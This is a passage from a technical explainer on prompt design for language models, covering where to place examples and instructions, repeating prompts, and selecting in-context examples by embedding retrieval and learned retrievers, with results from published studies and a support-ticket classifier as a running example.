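Causal attention also doesn't predict which order works better, because with the passage first, the model processes the passage without knowing the question, which could have hurt just as much. Apparently, models are better at comparing short options with a long passage they have already processed than at comparing a long passage with short options they have already processed. The gap between the two orders was 6 to 7 points for the shortest passages and 21 to 25 points for passages about three to four times as long. This fits the test with documents and instructions, where models also did better when the short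 part came after the long one.

### Giving the prompt twice

If either order leaves one part without information about the other, a builder can send the whole prompt twice in a row, so that every token in the second copy can draw on a complete first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about three or four improvements and as many losses.

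The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the causal-attention account predicts. The most dramatic gain was on an artificial task, naming the 25th person in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gains didn't come from the extra length.

When models reasoned step by step, the benefit of repeating the prompt mostly disappeared, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 tests showing no clear difference. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating the question, which has the same effect. They ran their tests in early 2025, and many newer models reason by default. On Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reasoning is always on, according to Anthropic, although the model still answers easy requests directly. Repetition is therefore most promising for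 small, fast models that answer immediately, and a ticket classifier may well use one. Repetition doubles the input, but ticket prompts are short, so it adds little text.

### Four places for the examples

The block of examples can move as well. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept the same five examples in the same order (which has effects of its own) and put them in four places:

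1. at the start of the system prompt, before the instruction
2. at the end of the system prompt, after the instruction
3. at the start of the user message, before the question
4. at the end of the user message, after the question

They ran ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on eight tasks, using 200 test inputs per task. For each position, they measured how much accuracy differed from the zero-shot score and how many answers changed compared with the third position, their default. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the tasks, averaged over the ten models.

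| Task | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| ARC (school science) | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| AG News (sorting news) | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a text) | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |

The first three positions are nearly tied. On MMLU, Cobbina and Zhou found no significant difference among them, while the position after the question was significantly worse than each. They report that the early positions do best on average but that no position is best everywhere, and they advise builders to test the placement. The table most clearly supports putting the examples somewhere before the question. A fifth task, MNLI, doesn't help compare the positions, because every model scored between 29% and 36% in every position, about what guessing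 among its three possible answers would give.

The text is inconsistent about the largest swing, giving it as 20 points in one place and 50 in another. The 20-point figure matches the smallest Qwen model's result on AG News, where its score fell from 76% with the examples at the start to 56% with them at the end. Up to 45.5% of its answers on that task flipped. The full results include a much larger drop. Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model scored 94% on MMLU with the examples at the start and 5% with them after the question.

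Neither of those two scores is a very believable measure of knowledge. At 94%, the small Cohere model would be 11 points ahead of a Qwen model nine times its size. At 5%, it would be far worse than guessing among four options. A likelier explanation for the low score is that the prompt ended with a solved example instead of the unsolved question, so the model may have continued the examples or answered in a form that the scoring rule couldn't parse. The same could happen to the ticket classifier if the builder put the new ticket above the two solved ones.

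Large models were mostly less sensitive. Qwen 72B scored between 81% and 83% on MMLU in all four positions, and Llama 3 70B between 77% and 81%. The main exception is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where Llama 3 70B scored about 6 with the examples in the system prompt, 12 with them before the question and 42 with them after it. These differences may not reflect arithmetic ability, because the score measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, and a model that gives only the correct number could score badly. The 3-billion-weight Llama scored 35 with the examples at the start, and it is unlikely to be six times better at arithmetic than the 70-billion-weight one.

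### System prompt or user message

The scores hardly changed between the second and third positions, even though the examples moved from the system prompt to the user message. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the effect of position from that of channel (system prompt or user message) more carefully. The experiment used multiple-choice questions that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, almost always gets right on its own. Ni put a short note naming a wrong answer at the end of the system prompt, at the top of the user message, or after the options. The first two places are in different parts of the chat, but both come just before the question.

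Moving the note between the two positions before the question changed the error rate by only a few points. Moving it from before the question to after the options changed the error rate much more, and the direction depended on what the note contained. When the note was a bare claim such as "The answer is B", the model got 10.9% of questions wrong with the note in the system prompt and 21.7% with it after the options. When a persuasive false argument followed the claim, the model got 67.2% wrong with the note before the question and 40.4% with it after the options. A second set of independently worded prompts gave the same pattern.

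This result comes from a single model and concerns a misleading note rather than an example or an instruction. Still, it gives good reason to distrust any general rule that a model gives most weight to what comes first or last. It also suggests that a builder can choose between the system prompt and the user message on other grounds, such as which instructions should take priority over the user's.

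### Long prompts

When a prompt contains tens of thousands of tokens, another effect, called "lost in the middle", may appear. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) traces it to experiments in which models answered questions from a stack of documents. Accuracy was highest when the relevant document came at the beginning or end of the prompt, and lower when it came in the middle. The paper notes that those experiments tested finding one fact, while an instruction has to apply all the time, so the pattern may not carry over to instructions.

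Recent tests suggest that the effect of position depends on prompt length. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens that mixed relevant and irrelevant items. Its accuracy measure was 0.022 higher when the relevant items came at the end rather than the start, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The test detected no drop in accuracy when relevant items were in the middle, though it had little power to find a small one. An exploratory run with three times as many items did show signs of a drop.

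In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, models fill in sentences missing from a text. The instruction and the candidate sentences normally come at the end. When the researchers moved the instruction elsewhere, accuracy rose for the gaps near its new position and fell for those further away. No single position is close to every part of a long document, so for tasks that concern the whole document, it might help to split the text and repeat the instruction with each piece, although *MGAL* didn't test this.

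For prompts with more than about 20,000 tokens of material, Anthropic recommends putting the documents near the top, above the question, the instructions and the examples. It also suggests asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it starts on the task, which brings them close to the answer. An earlier report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, already stressed putting the instructions at the end. A later Anthropic guide, which refers to the Claude 3 models, added that a question at the end could improve responses by up to 30% in tests. The current version keeps the advice but no longer gives the number.

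The advice agrees with the ratings of the two manual layouts and with the reading-comprehension results, both of which favoured putting the long text first. It is also compatible with the finding that examples do badly at the end of the prompt, because in Anthropic's order the examples come after the document and can still come before the question. Cobbina and Zhou also have one result on long inputs that fits the advice. They had six models summarize book chapters of about 5,000 tokens, with five examples that brought the prompt to about 23,000 tokens. The two largest models, Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B, wrote summaries closer to the reference when the chapter came before the examples. Three of the four smaller models did better with the examples first.

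Putting examples between a document and the question may make it harder for a model to use information from the very end of the document. Anthropic suspected that this happened in the Claude 2 tests because the examples pushed that information further from the answer. It considered the problem minor, since only a small part of a document is at its very end.

### Two layouts to try

For the manual, the evidence favours this order: the document, then any examples, then the instruction, then the customer's question. It is weaker for the ticket classifier, whose whole prompt is under 100 tokens. The examples should stay above the new ticket. The instruction could move down to stand next to it:

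```
Ticket: You charged me twice for March.
Category: Billing

Ticket: The app closes when I open a file.
Category: Technical

Assign the next support ticket to one category: Billing, Technical or Account.
Answer with the category only.

Ticket: {ticket}
Category:
```

Testing this version and the original on the 198 sorted tickets takes 396 runs. On a small model, the scores could differ by several points or more, and it is worth also testing a third version that gives the whole prompt twice. On a strong recent model, the two orders will probably score about the same, and the builder can keep whichever is easier to maintain.

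## Retrieving examples by embedding similarity

The ticket prompt uses the same two examples for every customer. For each new ticket, nearest-neighbour retrieval instead searches all the sorted tickets and often finds closer matches than those two.

### The procedure

The first step happens once, and software repeats the others for every test input.

1. Embed every case in the candidate pool and store the results.
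2. Embed the test input with the same encoder, the model that turns texts into embeddings.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the test input and each case in the pool.
4. Rank the cases and keep the *k* most similar.
5. Insert them into the template, each with its answer.
6. Send the finished prompt to the language model.

If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of the test input and the pool holds the cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, steps 3 and 4 select

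$$\mathcal{N}_k(x) = \underset{i \in \{1, \ldots, n\}}{\operatorname{top-}k}\; \cos\big(e(x), e(x_i)\big)$$

*Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this procedure by default, with freely available encoders such as all-mpnet-base-v2.

With embeddings of *d* numbers, already scaled to length 1, each search takes *n* × *d* multiplications. For 200 tickets and 1,536 numbers, that is 307,200. A language model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every token it processes, so the search adds almost no computation by comparison. Even a pool of 79,168 questions needs only about 122 million. The extra call to the encoder and the *k* examples that the language model has to process add more work than the search. Many providers also charge less for the start of a prompt if it stays the same between requests, and retrieved examples can lose this discount because they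 keep changing.

### A nearest neighbour with the wrong category

This example uses embeddings of only three numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. In order, the numbers measure how much a ticket concerns the app, invoices, and the customer's personal details. Single numbers in a real embedding rarely have such a clear meaning. A customer writes "The app freezes when I open an invoice", and the encoder turns this into (0.8, 0.6, 0). The pool has three tickets.

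| Solved ticket | Category | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app lists an invoice as unpaid, but I paid it. | Billing | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| The app closes when I rotate my phone. | Technical | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Please send my invoices to a new email address. | Account | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

All four embeddings have length 1, so the cosine for the first ticket is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

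The new ticket belongs in Technical, but its nearest neighbour is a Billing ticket. Both are about invoices in the app, and the embedding captures this shared topic. The category depends instead on which department can fix the problem.

With *k* = 1, the prompt contains a single example that looks a lot like the new ticket and ends in "Billing", so the model may well answer "Billing" too. With *k* = 2, the prompt also contains a Technical ticket about a misbehaving app. Counting categories would then give a tie, and breaking it in favour of the nearest example would give Billing again. A language model could still classify the new ticket correctly from the word "freezes".

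### KATE

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first tests of this method. They began by giving GPT-3 five random sets of examples for a film-review task. Its accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.8% with four of the sets and 86.9% with the other. They then tested it on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when the prompt contained the 10 most similar solved questions and 31% when it contained the 10 least similar.

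Their method, KATE, follows the six steps above. (The name stands for kNN-augmented in-context example selection, and kNN for *k* nearest neighbours.) They tested it on three kinds of task:

- **Judging film reviews.** The test inputs came from IMDB and the examples from a different collection, SST-2, to imitate a builder who has solved cases only for a similar task.
- **Describing tables.** In ToTTo, the model writes a sentence about selected cells of a Wikipedia table.
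- **Answering factual questions.** These came from Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA.

The general encoder was RoBERTa-large, a language model not trained for any particular task. A second version was trained further on sentence pairs, first to judge whether one sentence follows from the other and then to rate how similar they are in meaning. The baseline used random examples, with results averaged over five draws. The last column of the table shows the results of reusing the nearest examples' answers without GPT-3.

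| Task and measure | Examples | Random examples | KATE, general encoder | KATE, sentence-pair encoder | Nearest answers without GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (accuracy) | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| ToTTo (BLEU) | 2 | 28.4 | 41.0 | 38.8 | 14.1 |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| WebQuestions (exact match) | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 23.9 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

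BLEU measures how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one, ignoring details like articles and punctuation.

The paper's abstract reports gains of 44.3% on ToTTo and 45.5% on Natural Questions, both relative to the random baseline. In absolute terms, scores rose by 12.6 points on ToTTo and by 13.0 points on Natural Questions, where the baseline was 28.6. The first version, which Liu and colleagues posted in 2021, reports a ToTTo gain of 41.9% because KATE's ToTTo score in that version was 40.3.

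These gains are large, but retrieval didn't help everywhere. On TriviaQA, KATE with the general encoder did slightly worse than random examples. On IMDB, its 4-point lead is about one and a half times the standard deviation between random selections, so a good random selection could match it. The standard deviation on the question sets was at most 0.5 points, so those differences are much more reliable.

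Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples on Natural Questions, testing 5, 10, 20, 35 and 64. Both KATE and random selection improved with more examples, and KATE was ahead even at 5. They then cut the retrieval pool to sizes between 1,000 and 70,000 questions. KATE's score rose with the size of the pool, while the random baseline hardly changed. A bigger pool is more likely to contain a close match, but a random draw from it is no more relevant than before. The order of the retrieved examples made little difference, with scores between 41.6 and 42.8.

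Some of the retrieved examples suggest why the method works. With random examples, GPT-3 answered "the library of Congress" when asked where the Dewey decimal system came from. With retrieved examples, it correctly named Melvil Dewey. One of those examples was a question about where the formula for the area of a circle came from, with the answer "Archimedes", which showed what kind of answer was needed. For another test question, about which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, the retrieved examples included the same question in slightly different words, together with the answer.

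### What to embed, and with which encoder

The sentence-pair training helped on the factual questions, where the encoder needs to recognise when two questions ask for much the same thing. It lowered the score on IMDB and ToTTo. Two film reviews can discuss the same actors and plot but give opposite verdicts, so similarity of meaning is the wrong measure for them. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the encoder to classify the sentiment of SST-2 reviews, KATE's accuracy on IMDB rose to 93.4%.

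A builder can also retrieve examples without embeddings by using BM25, an older search method that scores two texts by the words they share, adjusting for how often those words occur and how long the texts are. Luo and colleagues describe it as a standard baseline that improves results on many tasks. BM25 would not match "refund" with "money back", though it may do better than an embedding on tickets with error codes.

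The builder must also choose which part of each case to embed. The simplest option is to embed only the questions and attach the answers afterwards, since the test input has no answer yet. If the builder embeds question and answer together, the search compares a bare question with a longer text of a different kind. Luo and colleagues suggest dual encoders for this, because they are trained on search or question answering and so learn to match questions with texts that look different. The answers can also be used to train an encoder to treat two questions as close if their answers are close. For the ticket classifier, the builder should probably embed the customer's message without greetings and signatures, since two tickets may otherwise match just because the same person sent them.

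Text embeddings can work poorly for tables. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had language models classify table rows from fields such as healthcare and finance. For each test row, they retrieved eight labeled rows, either by comparing the columns directly or by embedding each row as text. Over 19 datasets, Gemma3-12B averaged 84.2% with direct comparison and 68.5% with text embeddings. An encoder trained on prose probably isn't very sensitive to differences between numbers.

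An embedding of a whole sentence can also miss the detail that matters for a task. In relation extraction, a model has to name the relation between two particular people or things in a text, or state that there is none. In the sentence "Lisa works with her sister Anna at Siemens", Lisa and Anna are sisters, and Siemens is Lisa's employer. Each pair is a separate test input, but both inputs use the same sentence, so they have the same embedding and retrieval returns the same examples for both.

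In *GPT-RE*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried two remedies with a later version of GPT-3. The simple one is to name the pair in the text before embedding it, as in "The relation between 'He' and 'Lisa' in the context: He has a sister Lisa." The other is to take the embedding from a model they had trained on the whole training set to classify relations. The table shows F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the relations and most of the relations it names are correct.

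| Source of the examples | SemEval | TACRED | SciERC | ACE05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with balanced answers | 70.0 | 32.5 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Whole-sentence embedding | 79.9 | 33.5 | 21.0 | 6.3 |
| Embedding with the pair named | 81.0 | 37.4 | 26.5 | 8.7 |
| Embedding from the trained relation model | 91.9 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| Relation model alone, without GPT-3 | 89.9 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 70.1 |

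Compared with random examples, retrieving examples by whole-sentence similarity helped on SemEval, barely helped on TACRED, and did worse on ACE05. Naming the entity pair helped on all four sets, by 1 to 6 points. The trained embedding helped far more. GPT-3 tends to name a relation where there is none, and in three of the four sets 79% to 96% of the pairs have none. The trained encoder can find similar pairs that have no relation, so that they can be included in the prompt.

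This result is less impressive given the last row of the table, where the relation model does nearly as well on its own. Adding GPT-3 gains 0.6 to 2.4 points on three datasets and loses 1.4 on the fourth. Most of the performance apparently came from the encoder, which had learned from between 6,507 and 121,368 labeled examples.

Even with a suitable encoder, the most similar example isn't always the most useful one. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that selecting by similarity doesn't account for knowledge already in the language model. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, used a second model to rate the usefulness of the 20 nearest examples. Choosing eight based on these ratings raised the average accuracy of two small models by 3.3 to 6.3 points, but required 20 extra model runs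 per test input.

### Copying the neighbour's answer

If the examples most similar to the input mostly have the right answer for it, a model can score well by copying that answer. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) call this the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They had GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and gave the examples in the prompt either correct or random answers. Random answers lowered accuracy significantly when the examples were nearest neighbours of the input, but did little harm when the examples were chosen at random.

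Lyu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a review that says a media player may be cool but isn't worth the price. One of the three examples in the prompt was a very similar review. The model answered "great" when that example's answer was "great", and "terrible" when they changed it to "terrible". The model could also have been following the majority, since the change took the three examples from two "great" answers to two "terrible" ones.

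A cleaner test put the test review itself among the examples. When this copy had the wrong answer, GPT-J repeated that answer 73.9% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX did so 81.7% of the time. With randomly chosen, correctly answered examples, GPT-J got only about 16% of these reviews wrong. The scoring method may exaggerate the effect, because Lyu and colleagues compared how probable the review was after each possible answer, and a text that has already appeared after "terrible" in the prompt becomes very probable after "terrible".

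Newer and larger models are also influenced in this way. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories defined in the prompt. For BFRS, a dataset of reports on political violence in Pakistan, each prompt also included the 20 labeled reports most similar to the one being classified. When the researchers reassigned the categories on these examples but left the definitions unchanged, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.43 (out of 1). On the other two datasets it fell by less than 0.08, so the examples don't always override the definitions.

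Copying does no harm if the answers in the pool are right, and it may even be what the builder wants, for instance when a company's categories follow its own habits more than any written rule. But retrieval makes the quality of the pool much more important than it is with fixed examples. A builder can easily check two fixed tickets by hand, while one miscategorized old ticket in the pool can mislead the model about every new ticket that resembles it. When the answers are known to be unreliable, Lyu and colleagues suggest weakening the copying effect by using somewhat less similar texts and replacing the answers with synonyms, such as "good" for "great".

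### Voting without the model

To measure how much the language model contributes, a builder can retrieve the same examples and leave the model out. The most common category among the neighbours becomes the answer. If *F*₀ is the model's score without examples, *F*ₘ its score with retrieved examples and *F*ᵥ the score of the vote, the share of the gain that the vote recovers is

$$\frac{F_v - F_0}{F_m - F_0}$$

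Mishra and colleagues computed this share for Mistral-7B. On sentences from party manifestos, labeled with 49 categories, retrieval raised F1 on the test set from 0.404 to 0.551, and the vote recovered 75% of that gain. On BFRS, F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774, and the vote recovered 93% of the gain. On the third dataset, news reports about protests, retrieval gained too little for the share to mean much. Across the three datasets and two models, the language model beat the vote in five of six comparisons, but only by 0.015 to 0.056.

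Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on their tables with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and gave closer neighbours more weight in the vote. With all the training data in the pool, the vote averaged 85.5% accuracy and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.3%. The other three models were significantly worse than the vote, by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Language models are less suited to rows of numbers than to text, so this test is harder for them than the one on political texts.

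Both studies found that the language model helps mainly when the neighbours disagree. When the most common category had only four of the eight neighbours, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 3.6 points. When it had five to seven, the vote was more accurate than any of the models. This fits the ticket about the frozen invoice, whose neighbours belong to different categories, so that choosing between them requires reading the tickets. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers trained on the same examples. When the examples were relevant, the language models behaved much like these classifiers, on average more like a nearest-neighbour vote than like logistic regression. When the examples were less relevant, the language models did better than the classifiers, probably because they could fall back on what they had learned in training.

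On IMDB, whether copying answers from the retrieved examples could explain KATE's accuracy depends on the encoder. With the general encoder, a vote among the labels of the nearest reviews was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance, so copying can't explain KATE's 92.0%. With the encoder trained to judge reviews, the vote reached 92.5% and KATE 93.4%, so GPT-3 added only 0.9 points.

Liu and colleagues take the vote's low scores as evidence that retrieval and GPT-3 complement each other. That is probably right, but on factual questions the vote is a weak test for copying. It can only return an answer that is already in the pool, and most questions have a different answer from their neighbours. GPT-3 could copy the neighbour's answer when the pool contains the same question and use its own knowledge otherwise. It would then score far above the vote even though much of its gain came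 from copying.

### Near-duplicates between the pool and the test set

Repeated questions like the one about the Mughal Gardens are common in the three question collections that KATE uses. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, took 1,000 test questions from each collection and looked for training questions with the same meaning and the same answer. They found at least one for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. None of the collections contains exact duplicates, so a filter for identical texts would not have removed any of these pairs.

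Lewis and colleagues also built a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 69.4% of the repeated questions, 7.0% of the new questions whose answer occurs somewhere in the training set, and none of the rest.

KATE draws its examples from these training questions. If its whole gain of 13 points on Natural Questions came from the 32.5% of test questions that repeat a training question, accuracy on those would have to rise by 40 points, for example from 35% to 75%. This is possible, since copying the answer to the nearest training question gets 69.4% of them right. The published score combines repeated and new questions, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain would remain without the repeats. The gain from a larger pool is hard to interpret for the same reason, because a larger pool also contains more duplicates.

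Results on ToTTo suggest that retrieval still helps on unfamiliar tables, but only about half as much as on familiar ones. Part of ToTTo's test data shares many column names with the training set, and part shares none. KATE with the general encoder gained 17.2 BLEU points over random examples on the first part and 8.0 on the second.

Later studies check for this kind of leakage. Mishra and colleagues removed from the pool every text that also occurred in the test set, which for BFRS was 48 of about 21,000. As a further check on the manifesto sentences, they excluded examples from the same manifesto as the test sentence. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) computed the highest similarity between each of its 110 test questions and the training material. It counted a similarity of 0.8 or higher as a near-duplicate and found none.

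That threshold applies to the measures in that study, which mostly count shared words, so it doesn't transfer directly to embeddings. In the ticket example, two tickets with different problems had a similarity of 0.96. Measures based on shared words can also miss paraphrases. Lewis and colleagues relied on human annotators because they expected automatic checks both to flag false matches and to miss real ones. It is therefore sensible to rank the test inputs by their highest similarity to any example in the pool and read the top few dozen pairs.

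A test can include duplicates, because customers sometimes send the same complaint again and it is useful if the classifier then repeats the earlier decision. The test should contain about as many repeats as real use will. The builder can achieve this by splitting the tickets by date, with the older ones as the pool and the newer ones as test inputs.

With only 200 tickets, the builder may prefer to use all of them as both examples and test cases. The pool for each test ticket is then the other 199. If the builder forgets to remove the test ticket from the pool, it will rank first, with a similarity of 1 and its correct category attached. Comparing the fixed pair of examples with retrieved ones takes two runs of the language model for each remaining ticket, while the vote requires no runs. If the vote does as well as the model, the company could sort most tickets by embedding alone and use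 the language model only for those whose neighbours disagree.

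## Selecting examples for usefulness and variety

Nearest-neighbour retrieval picks the cases most like the test input, but these may not be the most useful. The ticket about the frozen invoice, for instance, had a nearest neighbour from the wrong category. The top *k* cases can also repeat each other. If five customers reported the same unpaid invoice, their tickets could fill the whole prompt, and all five would help the model little more than one would.

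An example is useful if it makes the correct answer more probable, and finding that out requires running the model. Similarity is easier to measure and can serve as a substitute. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two for robots that perform a task after seeing demonstrations of it. They ranked 20 demonstrations per task by usefulness, based on 600 trial runs. For putting a wine bottle on a rack, the demonstration most similar to the test scenes ranked 19th in usefulness. For putting ketchup in a basket, the most similar demonstration ranked 18th in usefulness, and the fourth most useful ranked 17th in similarity. These are two striking cases, and ranks of single demonstrations are noisy, but they show that the two rankings can differ greatly.

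### Training a retriever on the model's own probabilities

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, used a language model to find out which examples are useful, and then trained a small retriever to predict this. Their method, EPR (efficient prompt retriever), has five steps:

1. Take a solved case from the pool, with input *x* and correct answer *y*.
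2. Use BM25 to find 50 other cases whose answers share words with *y*.
3. Put each of these into a prompt as the only example, followed by *x*, and compute the probability that the model gives to *y*.
4. Label the five candidates with the highest probabilities as good and the five with the lowest as bad.
5. Repeat this for the other cases, then train two encoders, one for inputs and one for solved examples, to place each input near its good examples and away from its bad ones.

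The score of a candidate *e* in step 3 is

$$s(e) = P(y \mid e, x)$$

and the training in step 5 minimizes

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e^{+}))}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e^{+})) + \sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_j^{-}))}$$

where *e*⁺ is a good example, the *e*ⱼ⁻ are bad ones or examples that belong to other inputs, and sim is the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine formula. This quantity is small when the input is much closer to the good example than to the rest. For a new input, the software only has to embed it and search, as with ordinary embeddings.

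Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three tasks in which the model turns ordinary language into a formal structure. In BREAK it splits a question into steps, and in MTOP and SMCalFlow it turns requests like "call Zoey's wife" into commands. The table shows the percentage of GPT-Neo's outputs that were correct. GPT-Neo is an open model with 2.7 billion weights.

| How the examples were chosen | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
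|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Scoring with the test answer known | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

EPR beat sentence embeddings by 10 to 16 points. The last row shows how much a better retriever could still gain. Its scores come from applying step 3 to the test inputs themselves, which is impossible in practice because it requires the answers.

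One BREAK question asks for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. A retriever trained on word overlap between answers found "What destination has the fewest number of flights?", and with that example GPT-Neo got the question wrong. EPR found "What is the code of the city with the most students?", and GPT-Neo got it right. The question about students has a different subject, but its solution has the same steps in the same order, ending with a code.

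Much of the benefit still comes from copying. On MTOP, 84.5% of the outputs had the same structure as one of the examples. Of these, 71.6% were correct, compared with 23.4% of the outputs with a new structure.

Scoring the candidates takes the most computation. BREAK has about 44,000 solved cases with 50 candidates each, so scoring them takes 2.2 million runs of the model before training begins. However, a small model can do the scoring for a larger one. Rubin and colleagues trained the retriever on GPT-Neo's probabilities and measured gains of 5 to 11 points over BM25 on GPT-J, GPT-3 and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code. Scoring with the larger model itself made little difference on BREAK, where GPT-J's result rose from 31.5% to 33.6% and Codex's fell from 29.5% to 29.3%.

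### One retriever for many tasks

EPR needs a new retriever for every task. In *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained a single retriever, UDR, on about 40 tasks. UDR puts a short description of the task, such as "Summarize the text", in front of each case before embedding it.

UDR also uses more of the scores than EPR, which keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. UDR ranks the candidates and trains on pairs of them. A pair with ranks *r* and *r*′ has the weight 1/*r* − 1/*r*′, so putting the tenth candidate above the first counts 0.9, while putting the tenth above the ninth counts about 0.01. After a round of training, the retriever picks new candidates from the whole pool, the language model scores them, and training continues. This can find useful examples that share few words with the input or its answer.

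On 19 classification and multiple-choice tasks, GPT-Neo's average accuracy was 61.6% when choosing examples with sentence embeddings, 68.8% with EPR and 73.2% with UDR. On 18 writing tasks, the average score was 23.7 with sentence embeddings and 30.9 with UDR. News summaries hardly improved, perhaps because GPT-Neo had seen so many in training that any example was enough.

One of the largest gains was on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-Neo scored 34.1% with random examples, which is about chance, and 73.8% with examples chosen by UDR. The retriever had probably learned from up to 30,000 solved cases which answer suits which input, and it supplied examples with that answer for GPT-Neo to copy. Eight well-chosen examples are unlikely to have made GPT-Neo able to do the task itself. Comparing GPT-Neo's score with that of a simple vote among the retrieved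 examples' answers would show how much GPT-Neo adds.

UDR took about eight days to train on eight A100 graphics processors, so most builders would want to reuse it rather than train their own. There is fairly good evidence that reuse works. On four datasets it hadn't been trained on, UDR beat sentence embeddings by 5 to 21 points. Li and colleagues also found that it helped models with 1.3 billion to 175 billion weights, though they tested this on only two tasks.

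### Choosing a set of examples

EPR and UDR score each candidate on its own, so they can still return five versions of one case. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that usefulness depends on the composition of the set as well as the quality of each example.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, choose the set as a whole. Their method, CEIL, uses a determinantal point process, a way of giving sets a probability that falls as their members become more alike. For two candidates with embeddings of length 1 and a similarity of *s* to each other, the determinant in question is

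$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

This is 1 if the candidates are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. CEIL multiplies it by a term for relevance, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the candidates' similarities to the test input:

$$\text{score} = e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\lambda}\,(1 - s^2)$$

The number λ sets the balance, and a smaller λ gives relevance more weight.

The new ticket about the frozen invoice had a similarity of 0.96 to its nearest neighbour, a Billing ticket, and 0.80 to a Technical ticket. If the pool also holds a second Billing ticket, about a paid invoice, with a similarity of 0.95 to the new ticket and 0.99 to the first Billing ticket, plain retrieval with *k* = 2 returns both Billing tickets. The determinant for this pair is only 0.02, compared with 0.64 for the first Billing ticket and the Technical ticket, which have a similarity of 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the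 mixed pair scores about seven times as high as the Billing pair, but with λ = 0.01, the Billing pair scores about 100,000 times as high as the mixed pair. Ye and colleagues therefore try several values of λ for each task.

For larger sets, CEIL picks from the 100 nearest cases one at a time, always adding the one that raises the set's score most. Ye and colleagues drew 50 sets of 16 examples for each solved case, had GPT-Neo compute the probability of the correct answer after each set, and trained the encoders to give higher scores to sets that made the correct answer more probable.

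Over 12 datasets, the average score was 45.7 with plain similarity, 53.4 with EPR and 56.8 with CEIL. Variety seems to explain little of CEIL's gain. With untrained encoders, the determinant averaged 45.4, slightly worse than plain similarity. On six of the datasets, Ye and colleagues also used CEIL's trained encoders with plain top-*k* retrieval. This averaged 60.3, compared with 60.7 for full CEIL and 56.7 for EPR, so most of the improvement over EPR came from the extra training.

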